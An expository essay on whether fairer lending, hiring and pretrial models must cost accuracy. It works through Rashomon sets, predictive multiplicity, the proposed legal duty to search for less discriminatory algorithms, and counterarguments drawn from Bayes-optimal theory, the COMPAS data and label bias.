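# Whether Fairer Models Cost Accuracy When Many Near-Optimal Models Exist

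## Accuracy, selection rates and sets of near-optimal models

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, a candidate will do a job well, or a defendant will reoffend. A model can predict accurately and still approve one group, such as men, far more often than another. Much research on algorithmic discrimination has assumed that a firm can narrow this gap only by accepting less accurate predictions.

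The assumption that fairer models are less accurate is in doubt because many prediction problems have a large number of almost equally accurate models. These models can produce different decisions for the same person, so the gap between two groups' approval rates can vary from model to model. Some researchers conclude that a firm can usually find a model with a smaller gap and little or no loss of accuracy. Others answer that accuracy does fall, or that the burden falls on the individuals whose decisions change when the firm switches models.

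### A bank with two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, and knows who would repay. In group A 420 people would repay, and in group B 220 would. The groups' *base rates*, the shares of each group that have the outcome the bank wants to predict, are therefore 70% and 55%.

The bank would compare any replacement against the model it already uses, the *baseline model*. This model approves 420 people in group A (not quite the same 420) and 200 in group B. Its *selection rates* are 70% and 50%, a *selection-rate gap* of 20 percentage points. Of the 620 people it approves, 530 repay, and of the 380 it rejects, 270 would have defaulted. The model is right about 800 people in 1,000, so its *accuracy* is 80%. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, also use "accuracy" to mean the fraction of predictions that are correct,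 and add that a developer can only estimate it, since nobody has data on every possible applicant.

A model can be very accurate on the data used to build it but inaccurate for new people. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, give the example of a nearest-neighbours model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case and so is perfectly accurate on its training data. Developers therefore keep some records out of training and model choice, and use these *held-out data* to estimate performance on new people.

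Selection rates are easier to measure than accuracy. A lender can calculate them from its own decisions if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Measuring accuracy requires outcomes, and a lender sees repayment only from the people it approved, sometimes years later. Laufer and colleagues therefore regard the usual measures of accuracy as unreliable on data a firm collects after deploying a model.

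### Why training gives no single model

Training searches a class of models, such as decision trees of limited depth or neural networks of a given design, for one that fits past data well. The result depends on choices with no single right answer. The developer decides which features to include, which people's records to train on, which class of model to use and how to set its adjustable options. Many training procedures also start from random numbers, which a "seed" determines. Black and colleagues describe each choice as a fork, where another path might have led to a model of similar accuracy.

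The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. He noted that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and that many of them generally have an error within 1% of the lowest. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also ran a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

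The effect of the random seed varies by problem. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their seeds. In one set of runs, networks that recognised spoken letters averaged 86.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while networks that classified pictures of clothing averaged 93.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A one-point tolerance includes nearly all of the clothing pool but excludes much of the speech pool. Neither task involves decisions about people, so these results are evidence about how common near-ties are, not about fairness.

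In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) divide these choices into those developers make for a known effect, those they make out of convention or convenience, and arbitrary ones such as the seed. Developers can learn the effect of an arbitrary choice only by training several models and comparing them, so a firm that trains only one does not know what selection-rate gap another seed would have produced.

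### The Rashomon set

Researchers call the collection of near-ties the *Rashomon set*. Let H be a class of models, let error(h) be the share of people about whom model h is wrong (one minus its accuracy), and let ε be the *tolerance*, the loss of accuracy within which another model still counts as comparable. Then

R(ε) = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(best) + ε },

where "best" is the model in H with the lowest error. If the best model in the bank's class scores 81% and the tolerance is one point, the baseline model at 80% is just inside.

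Authors apply this definition differently, which affects how many models a search can consider. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure from a reference model, which may be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how severe an injury is. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure from the baseline model and count errors on the training data. Apicella and colleagues measure from the best network in their pool and use held-out data. The choice of benchmark alone can change which models qualify. With a one-point tolerance, the cutoff is 79% accuracy when measured from the bank's baseline and 80% when measured from the best model. A firm with a mediocre baseline therefore has more alternatives that count as comparable, some of them more accurate than the model it uses now.

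The tolerance ε has no natural value either. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats it as dependent on the application. Black and colleagues have in mind differences too small to notice in use, such as 97.8989% against 97.8990%. Marx and colleagues would allow larger differences, because a model that does slightly worse on the available data may do better in deployment. They would set ε large enough that the set probably contains the model that will perform best there, so a model within the tolerance may be no less accurate in deployment. A business that accepts a one-point loss is instead using ε to mean how much accuracy it is willing to give up.

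*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes listing every near-optimal model as generally intractable, so researchers either sample models or search for ones with a property they want. If a search finds no model with a smaller gap, one may still exist, unless the method is guaranteed to find it.

### When good models disagree

*Predictive multiplicity* is the fact that models in the Rashomon set give different predictions for the same person. In the formal version from Marx and colleagues, a problem has this property if at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline about at least one person in the data. (They also proposed measures of how many people such disagreements affect.)

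It can occur with a tolerance of zero. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each of the four combinations. The outcome is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff, can get at most three of the four groups right, for an accuracy of 75%. Four different linear models reach this accuracy, and each gets a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

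Two models can disagree about individuals and still have the same selection rate for each group. If a second model rejects ten people in group B whom the first approved, and approves ten others in group B whom the first rejected, twenty people get different decisions but the group's selection rate stays the same. Black and colleagues distinguish between these individual and aggregate effects. Predictive multiplicity makes a smaller gap between groups possible but does not guarantee one, because the changed decisions may cancel out within each group or widen the gap.

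### What it costs to change one person's prediction

Whether they can do so with little loss of accuracy depends on how uncertain the outcomes are. Let p be the true probability that a person with a given set of features will repay, meaning the share of all people with those features who do. The *Bayes-optimal model* is the most accurate model possible with the available features, and it selects everyone with p above one half. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that this cutoff treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a lender that loses more on a default than on a missed customer would set it higher. The chapter also notes that the model is theoretical and that a developer may be unable to build it from finite data.

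Now suppose another model reverses the Bayes-optimal prediction for one person, a change known as a *flip*. The Bayes-optimal prediction is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and the reversed one with probability min(p, 1 − p). The expected number of correct predictions therefore falls by

max(p, 1 − p) − min(p, 1 − p) = |2p − 1|.

Flipping a prediction at p = 0.5 does not change expected accuracy. A flip at p = 0.52 loses an average of 0.04 correct predictions, and a flip at p = 0.9 loses 0.8, as much as twenty flips at 0.52. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses these losses to define the tolerance for N people: a model stays within ε of the Bayes-optimal model's accuracy as long as the losses from all its flips add up to no more than Nε. For the bank, a one-point tolerance allows a total loss of ten correct predictions, enough for 250 flips at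 p = 0.52 or twelve at p = 0.9.

In practice, nobody observes p, so Dai and colleagues estimate it with models trained on four-fifths of the data and applied to the remaining fifth. A firm's baseline is also seldom Bayes-optimal. If it rejects someone whose p is above one half, approving that person instead raises expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, so a firm can sometimes reduce the gap and improve accuracy at the same time.

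If 48 of the people the bank approves in group A and 48 of the people it rejects in group B all have a p of one half, an alternative model can reverse these 96 decisions without lowering expected accuracy. It approves 372 people in group A and 248 in group B, which is 62% of each, so the gap falls from 20 points to zero. The bank still makes 620 loans. Since half of each set of 48 would repay, it still expects 530 loans to be repaid, and its accuracy stays at 80%. If the 48 people in group A instead had a p of 0.7 and the 48 in group B a p of 0.3, each reversal would reduce the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4, and accuracy would drop by about 3.8 points. The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many people near the cutoff each group contains, and on which side of it the baseline puts them.

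### Gaps in selection and gaps in error

Some studies compare groups by the selection-rate gap, and others by the mistakes the model makes. The *true positive rate* is the model's approval rate among people who would repay, and the *false positive rate* is its approval rate among people who would not. The figures for the bank's two models are as follows.

| | Baseline model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
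| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate, A and B | 70% and 50% | 62% and 62% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 86% and 77% | 80% and 88% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 33% and 17% | 20% and 30% |

The alternative model selects both groups at equal rates, but its error rates still differ between them. Creditworthy applicants in group A are now less likely to get a loan than those in group B, which reverses the disparity under the baseline.

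Because the base rates differ, a model with no gap in error rates can still have a gap in selection rates. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, so it would make no errors in either group, but its selection-rate gap would equal the difference in base rates, here 15 points. A study that reports a smaller gap in error rates may therefore not have reduced the gap in selection rates, and vice versa. Dai and colleagues measure gaps in selection, true positive and false positive rates separately, while Laufer and colleagues work with selection rates. Some credit models predict default instead of repayment, which makes "positive" the bad outcome and swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

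### Where the less discriminatory alternative comes from

Interest in selection rates owes much to American discrimination law, under which people can bring a *disparate impact* claim against a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes the three steps of such a claim in employment. The plaintiff first shows that the practice has this effect. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. Claims in housing and lending have followed a similar pattern, but under a federal rule of April 2026, described in the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation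 B Overhaul* (2026), the federal credit statute does not allow disparate impact claims. When the practice is a model, the alternative can be a *less discriminatory algorithm* (LDA), another model that serves the firm's purpose comparably well with a smaller selection-rate gap. Laufer and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which the alternative must be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap, with a reasonable projection that both will hold for future applicants. The bank's alternative model would pass if its figures also held for future applicants.

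## The case that a fairer model of equal accuracy usually exists

Because so many models are about equally accurate, Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue, developers can often pursue fairness at no cost to accuracy. Two of them then joined three other researchers to make a stronger claim in a law review article. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that whenever a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller selection-rate gap almost always exists. Their reasoning has four steps:

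1. A model that makes mistakes could make the same number of mistakes about different people.
2. Changing who the mistakes are about can change how often the model selects each group.
3. A developer who chooses a model for accuracy alone is unlikely to end up with the smallest gap available at that accuracy.
4. Therefore a comparable model with a smaller gap almost always exists.

### Twenty applicants and four mistakes

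Black, Koepke and colleagues point out that if a model is wrong about one person out of ten, ten different models have that error rate, each wrong about a different person. They then compare two models that are both 80% accurate on a population with equal numbers of men and women, but only one selects men and women at the same rate.

Suppose there are 10 men and 10 women, and 5 people in each group are qualified.

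| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 7, of whom 5 are qualified | 5, of whom 4 are qualified |
| Women selected | 3, all qualified | 5, of whom 4 are qualified |
| Mistakes about men | 2 unqualified men selected | 1 unqualified man selected, 1 qualified man rejected |
| Mistakes about women | 2 qualified women rejected | 1 unqualified woman selected, 1 qualified woman rejected |
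| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Selection-rate gap | 40 points | 0 points |

Each model selects ten people, eight of them qualified. An employer that cares only about how many qualified candidates it hires has no reason to prefer Model A.

Models like Model B are common. There are 4,845 ways to make exactly four mistakes about 20 people. Selecting an unqualified man or rejecting a qualified woman moves the gap 10 points in men's favour, and rejecting a qualified man or selecting an unqualified woman moves it 10 points the other way. All four of Model A's mistakes favour men, which is true of only 210 combinations. In 2,025 combinations, or 42%, the mistakes cancel out and the gap is zero.

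One objection is that firms care about more than the total number of mistakes. A lender, for instance, may want an alternative to match its current model's false positive rate as well as its accuracy, since defaults are expensive. Black, Koepke and colleagues reply that many models can also meet a stricter definition of performance, although each added requirement leaves fewer of them. In the example, if an alternative must also match Model A's two wrong selections and two wrong rejections, the number of combinations with no gap drops from 2,025 to 825, and Model B is still one of them.

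### Why accuracy alone seldom finds the smallest gap

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to find models with a smaller gap unless they test for one. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to favour such models and may never measure the gap. Black, Raghavan and Barocas warn that such a developer can make "an arbitrarily bad pick" on fairness among equally accurate models.

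A footnote in the law review article explains the phrase "almost always." Studies suggest that there are often many equally accurate models, so a firm is very unlikely to pick the least discriminatory one by accident. If it picks any other, a less discriminatory model exists. The footnote also cites experiments as evidence that developers miss better models, but those experiments concern robustness (whether a model keeps working when conditions change) and explainability. They support the claim about selection rates only by analogy.

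The inference also doesn't show that an alternative would reduce the gap by a meaningful amount, as the argument requires, because a model's gap can be above the minimum by very little. In a larger version of the example, with 1,000 men, 1,000 women and 400 mistakes that fall at random, the gap would be exactly zero only about 4% of the time, so a developer who ignored the gap would nearly always miss the minimum. But the gap would usually be under 2 points, so searching for a fairer model would achieve little.

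Random mistakes would essentially never produce a 40-point gap in a population of that size. A firm with such a gap probably has a systematic problem, such as a feature that understates women's qualifications, and retraining on the same features may well reproduce it. The number of possible combinations is therefore a poor guide to how easily a developer could find a better model. This suggests looking beyond the random seed, and the authors recommend exploring choices throughout development, including the features and the outcome the model predicts.

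The article's wording is sometimes more careful than its headline claim. In one passage, Black, Koepke and colleagues say that multiplicity guarantees a model of similar accuracy with different predictions, which "may" reduce disparities. They also say that a large reduction is not guaranteed, because there are limits to how far a developer can redistribute mistakes, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and searching takes resources.

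### How much room the mistakes leave

Black, Raghavan and Barocas acknowledge that a perfect model has no mistakes to redistribute. More generally, they prove that two models with the same error rate can disagree about at most twice that share of people. Two models with a 20% error rate can disagree about up to 40% of applicants, but at 2% they can disagree about no more than 4%.

The 20-person example favours the argument because men and women have equal base rates. A perfect model would select five men and five women, so only mistakes can create a gap. When base rates differ, even a perfect model has a gap. However, Laufer and colleagues find that this rules out an equally accurate model with no gap only when the baseline model is already very accurate.

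A model that still makes many mistakes can also have little room to change its predictions without losing accuracy, if the outcomes are hard to predict and the model is already close to Bayes-optimal. Suppose everyone's true probability p of the outcome is at least c away from one half. Flipping one person's Bayes-optimal prediction then raises the expected number of errors by at least 2c. A model whose error rate is d above the lowest possible can therefore differ from the Bayes-optimal model on at most d/(2c) of people, and two such models can differ from each other on at most d/c. If c = 0.2 and both error rates are 2 percentage points above the minimum, the two models can disagree on at most 10% of people. As d approaches zero, the models' predictions converge, and so do their selection rates.

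Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who prove this result, reply that real models are far enough from the optimum that equally accurate ones can still differ considerably. They add that greater accuracy can even increase disagreement between models, because developers often improve accuracy by switching to a more flexible type of model, such as a neural network, whose predictions depend more on arbitrary choices in training. The law review article cites an audit of the hiring-assessment company Pymetrics as evidence that models in regulated fields can be very far from Bayes-optimal. It is hard to know how far a particular firm's model is from the optimum, since nobody observes p.

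Paul Ohm, in a review of the article for Jotwell (2024), accepts that fairness may reduce accuracy in an idealised, maximally accurate model. But he argues that real developers stop once a model is accurate enough for their purposes, so they are weighing a smaller gap against the time, money and computing needed to find a model that has one. This is the most persuasive version of the case because it holds even if the best possible model is unfair, as long as firms stop well short of that model.

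### A list of decisions is not yet a model

The count of 4,845 includes every possible set of decisions with four mistakes, whether or not any training method could produce it. A model has to treat people with identical features the same way. Suppose the employer knows only whether each applicant holds a certain certificate. Seven men hold it, five of whom are qualified, and three women hold it, all of whom are qualified. Among those without it, all three men are unqualified and two of the seven women are qualified. Selecting everyone with the certificate gives Model A. The only other fixed rules are to select everyone, no one, or only the people without the certificate, and these are 50%, 50% and 20% accurate. No rule based on the certificate produces Model B's 20 decisions.

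With only this information, Model A is also Bayes-optimal, so the example falls under an exception that Black, Koepke and colleagues already grant. They would respond by looking for other features. They note that collecting more data can be expensive but is also among the steps most likely to improve accuracy, so it may pay for itself. Real models usually have many features, which allow far more rules than one certificate does. Whether one of those rules has a much smaller gap is an empirical question, and they cite a study of a criminal risk tool and an outside monitor's review of the lender Upstart as evidence.

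The opposite problem arises when the data are detailed enough to tell every applicant apart. Laufer and colleagues prove that there is then always a rule with perfect accuracy on older data and no gap between groups on newer data. The rule selects everyone in the older data who had the good outcome and everyone in the newer data, so it would be useless to a lender. Because a plaintiff could nearly always construct something similar, Laufer and colleagues base their test for an alternative on projected results for future applicants. If a plaintiff offered a complex neural network in place of a firm's simple regression, better results on existing data would not be enough to pass the test.

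Laufer and colleagues also show that, even for a firm that knows everything about its population, deciding whether any model matches the baseline's performance with a smaller gap is NP-complete. Such problems are widely believed to have no efficient general solution. But the firm can efficiently find a model as close as it likes to the least discriminatory one. If the law required an alternative to be better by more than a trivial amount, the difficulty of finding the best one would be a weak excuse. A real firm has only a sample of its population, so its task is harder than the one in the proof.

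Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a fairer model of equal accuracy usually exists, but they say a developer will struggle to find any specific equally accurate model and may never find the least discriminatory one. They still consider a search "extremely likely" to turn up some improvement.

### The proposed duty to search

In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff normally has to produce a less discriminatory alternative at the third step. Black, Koepke and colleagues would shift part of that burden to the firm at the second step, where it defends its model as necessary. They argue that a model isn't necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally effective one with a smaller disparity, so the firm should have to show that it searched before putting the model into use. They also want regulators to require these searches without waiting for a lawsuit.

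The paper draws legal support from *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that business necessity requires the absence of an acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the third step of a disparate impact case, in which the plaintiff has the burden of showing that such an alternative exists. The paper reads the later decision as giving plaintiffs another way to win without relieving defendants of the earlier burden. That reading is disputable because Congress expressly made plaintiffs responsible in 1991 for showing an alternative employment practice. The paper acknowledges that no court had yet addressed the duty it proposes. Its argument also covered lending, but the federal rule of April 2026 has since ended disparate impact claims under the credit statute.

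The practical argument for the duty is stronger. Developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one, and could measure the gap at the same time. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model, a significant part of its training data, or both, and a rejected applicant usually has neither. Even with the company's cooperation, Upstart's monitor needed most of two years to identify viable alternatives. Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one.

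Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of the article, say a firm would have to collect or infer applicants' group membership and test the model for disparities before and after deployment. It would then have to look for alternatives, record why it stopped looking, and have a process for adopting what it found. How much effort is reasonable would depend on cost, industry practice and the size of the disparity. They say that adding a measure of the disparity to the routine tuning of a model's settings would be nearly trivial, while gathering new data could be expensive. The firm would also have to justify its measure of performance and its tolerance for differences in performance, because a narrow enough definition could exclude every alternative.

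Critics object that such a search has no clear stopping point. In a 2019 article, Scherer, King and Mrkonich accepted that many equally accurate models exist, but argued that no employer can be sure of finding the least discriminatory one. They concluded that a plaintiff should win at the third step only if the employer had considered an alternative and rejected it. Black, Koepke and colleagues answer that they ask for a reasonable search, not proof that nothing better exists. Their rule also gives firms a reason to search, whereas the 2019 proposal would make it safer not to.

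*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a firm to decide when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The firm first weighs the cost of training one more model against the value of a smaller gap. As it trains models, the method calculates an upper limit on the improvement to expect from the next one, and this limit holds with high probability. Once the limit is too low to justify the cost, the firm can stop and show the calculation to a court. The guarantee applies only to repeated runs of a training procedure that the firm fixed in advance, so it can't rule out improvements from different features or new data.

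Another objection is that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups may itself be discrimination. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam after firefighters had taken it. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a firm comparing models before using any of them is in a different position, because no applicant yet has a settled expectation about the result. The firm would use group membership to test the models, not to decide individual applications. They concede that the law is less clear about methods that use group membership during training.

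How much a firm should have to prove depends partly on how safe it is to presume that an alternative exists. Black, Koepke and colleagues call this "safe to assume" and think the only issue is how much to spend on finding one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead starts from the hypothesis that no alternative exists and tests whether finite data contradict it. It also requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. Model B meets this condition because both models are 80% accurate for men and for women. The starting presumption matters most when data are scarce, because a small sample may fail to reveal an alternative that exists. A firm could then keep its model under the statistical test, but under the proposed duty it would still have to show that it had looked for an alternative.

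## The case that reducing disparity has a real cost

Black, Koepke and colleagues make an exception to their claim for models that are already Bayes-optimal, which may have no equally accurate alternative with a smaller gap. Other researchers start from that exception and conclude that if a decision-maker already has the best model available and must make its selection rates more equal, accuracy may stay the same or fall, but can't rise.

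### Why a constraint cannot improve the best model

Suppose a bank has listed every model it might use and found the most accurate one. A rule capping the selection-rate gap at 5 points removes some models from the list and adds none. If the best model stays on the list, the bank loses no accuracy. If it doesn't, the bank has to use a less accurate one, unless an equally accurate model remains. Such ties do happen in restricted model classes, as in the example from Marx and colleagues. But if the bank can use any rule based on its features, and nobody's true probability p is exactly at the cutoff, the Bayes-optimal model is the only one with the highest accuracy.

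When base rates differ between groups, the best model is likely to have a gap. If a larger share of group A would repay, a larger share will usually have a p above the cutoff. This doesn't always hold, because selection depends on how many people are above the cutoff, not on the group's average p. For example, if everyone in group A has a p of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and half has 0.3, both base rates are 60%, but the Bayes-optimal model selects all of group A and only half of group B.

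Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, express this argument as a curve. For each level of fairness that a rule might require, they find the most accurate model that meets it and measure how much less accurate it is than the best model without the requirement. An earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), proves that this loss is zero up to the level of fairness the best model already has, and that it never falls as the requirement gets stricter. It also proves that the curve is convex when the requirement limits the selection-rate gap, so each further point of reduction loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) similarly shows that if the best model's gap is already under a cap, that model remains the best choice.

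The model that achieves the lowest cost has a simple form. Let q be the probability that a person with given features belongs to the group with the higher selection rate, and let c be the ordinary cutoff. The best constrained model selects a person when

p − c > λ(q − k),

where k is a constant and λ is larger when the fairness requirement is stricter. With c and k at 0.5 and λ at 0.2, someone whose features make membership in the favoured group 90% likely needs a p above 0.58, while someone for whom it is 10% likely needs only 0.42. If the model knows each person's group, q is always 0 or 1, and the rule becomes one cutoff for each group, here 0.6 and 0.4. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of adjusted cutoff to cases with several protected characteristics, such as race and sex together.

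Moving the cutoff changes decisions only for people between the old cutoff and the new one, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from those changes. Menon and Williamson show that this total depends on how closely the outcome and group membership are aligned. If the features that predict repayment also predict who is in group A, closing the gap means reversing decisions about people far from the cutoff. The best model has a small gap to begin with if the features carry little information about group membership. They stress that the trade-off comes from the problem rather than the technique, so a better algorithm can't remove it.

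"The problem" includes the features the firm has collected, so new features would produce a different curve. The proofs also assume the decision-maker knows the true probabilities, and Menon and Williamson leave the effect of working from a finite sample to future research.

### The Broward County estimates

The best-known estimate of the cost, now a historical one, comes from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), which studied whether to detain defendants before trial. "Selection" here means detention, so the group with the higher rate is worse off. The paper assumes that policymakers weigh the violent crime that detention prevents against the costs of detention. If detaining one person costs as much as a fraction c of a violent crime, the best policy is to detain everyone whose probability of committing one is at least c,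 whatever their race. If detention rates must be equal across races, the best policy is to detain the same share of each group, starting with the riskiest people, which generally requires a different cutoff for each race.

The study used records of 3,377 black and white defendants, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. The researchers trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, leaving race out of its inputs. They chose cutoffs that would detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

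A policy with a single cutoff detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. The researchers compared this policy with three that met a fairness requirement while still detaining 30% of defendants overall.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
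|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A 30% detention rate in a population of 3,377 means about 1,013 detainees. Under equal detention rates, about 172 of them would be "low risk," meaning that the single-cutoff policy would have released them. The same number of higher-risk people would be released instead, so about one decision in ten would change.

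These figures are for removing the whole 22-point gap. Because the loss is convex in the amount of the gap removed, removing half should in principle cause at most half the loss. A less discriminatory algorithm only has to narrow the gap, so the 9% figure overstates the loss from a modest improvement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also moved the cutoffs on one set of risk scores and did not search for other models. That matters because the scores are estimates from a few facts about each person, such as age, sex and prior convictions. If they were each defendant's true risk, no other model with the same features could do better.

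To address disparities, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting more data to reduce errors, raising the cutoff so that courts detain fewer people of every race, or replacing jail with community supervision. They object to separate cutoffs by race, under which a court could release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They regard a single cutoff as an important kind of equality in itself, and expect American courts to apply their strictest constitutional test to cutoffs that differ by race.

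### Whether equal rates help the disadvantaged group

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that equal selection rates can harm members of the group that fares worse. This matters because better outcomes for that group might otherwise justify the lost accuracy. The paper's main example is screening for type 2 diabetes, which takes time and money and typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. The researchers estimated risk for about 18,000 people in a national health survey, using age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity.

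At the 1.5% cutoff, a doctor would screen 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of White patients, or about 85% overall. To equalise the rates, the doctor could screen the riskiest 85% of each group. The cutoff would rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients and fall to about 1% for White patients. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and White patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would be given a test whose expected harms outweigh its expected benefits.

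The conclusion that every group loses depends on keeping the overall screening rate at 85%. If the doctor screened 93% of each group, no Asian patient would lose a worthwhile test, and the only harm would be unnecessary tests for everyone else. The example also differs from most discrimination claims because the minority groups already receive the beneficial decision at a higher rate. In lending, the usual complaint is that a minority group has a lower approval rate, so equalising the rates would give its members more loans.

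The objection still partly applies to lending, because defaulting on a loan can hurt the borrower. But a lender sets its cutoff for its own profit, while the diabetes cutoff reflects the patient's interests, so an applicant just below the lender's cutoff may be right to want the loan.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find that reducing disparity lowers the total benefit when resources are scarce, but they don't treat that loss as decisive. They simulated a city with a $10,000 budget for rides to court, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The allocation that most increased court appearances added 730 and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides added 710, about 3% fewer. Of 144 Americans asked about choices like these, only 19% preferred the most efficient allocation. The researchers say no single choice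 is correct.

### Doubts about the size of the gains

Hays and colleagues report that Pace (2022, 2023) and Scherer, King and Mrkonich (2019) doubt that less discriminatory algorithms meaningfully reduce disparities. Pace also shared the worry about an endless search, objecting in a 2022 post on a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed."

If a firm's model is close to the best possible one, the doubt that disparity can be reduced much without losing accuracy fits the theory, because only decisions near the cutoff can be changed with little or no loss. The theory predicts no such limit for a firm with a mediocre model, so the sceptics would need evidence about the models firms actually have. The complaint that the search for a fairer model could go on forever is weaker than it was in 2022, because firms now have a rule for when to stop retraining.

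### What if the recorded outcomes are biased?

Another reply is that developers measure accuracy against *labels*, the outcomes recorded in the data, and these labels can be wrong in ways that disadvantage one group.

Suppose an employer has records on 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group are good at the job. Managers rate all 50 of the good men as good, but only 40 of the good women. A model that reproduces the ratings perfectly selects 50 men and 40 women. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but it wrongly rejects ten good women, so its true accuracy is 95%. A model that correctly selects all 50 good men and all 50 good women has a measured accuracy of 95% and a true accuracy of 100%. Closing the gap therefore lowers measured accuracy by 5 points but raises true accuracy by 5 points.

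In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this idea by simulation, since nobody has unbiased labels for real data. In one experiment they treated recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data as the truth and removed records until both groups had the same base rate. They then added a known amount of bias linked to group membership to the labels, trained ordinary and fairness-constrained models on these biased labels, and scored each model against both the biased and the original labels. The fairer models sometimes did worse on the biased labels, as earlier studies had found, but they did better on the original labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias.

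This result depends largely on the equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the original difference in base rates, fairness lowered accuracy even against the true labels until the label bias was large enough for it to help. They acknowledge that their finding can look circular, because they assume a fair truth and then find that fair models match it better. They reply that the result was not guaranteed, since a model that guesses at random is also fair. They describe the earlier trade-off results as sound under different assumptions. *How to Be Fair?* explains their results mathematically and identifies situations in which minimising a measure of unfairness doesn't produce the fairest outcome.

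Bias can also affect the features while the labels are correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, study a case where the features separate qualified from unqualified people less well in a disadvantaged group. In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each of these averages. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cutoffs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. With these cutoffs, the model misses 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group.

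Lowering the second cutoff to 2 equalises these misses, but it lets in more unqualified people, and accuracy in the disadvantaged group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. Dutta and colleagues prove that in such cases there is always an "ideal" version of the data on which the fairer model is also the most accurate. In this example, the ideal data has unqualified people in both groups scoring 0 on average, and a cutoff of 2 is then the most accurate for both groups, at 97.7%.

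This is weaker support for equal selection rates than it may seem. The proof shows that a suitable ideal version exists, not that it describes the world, and more than one version can qualify. Dutta and colleagues also aim for equal true positive rates rather than equal selection rates. In their example, the original cutoffs select 50% of each group, and the lower cutoff creates a selection-rate gap of about 7 percentage points. Their more practical result is that an extra feature makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to tell apart exactly when it contains information about the outcome that the existing features lack.

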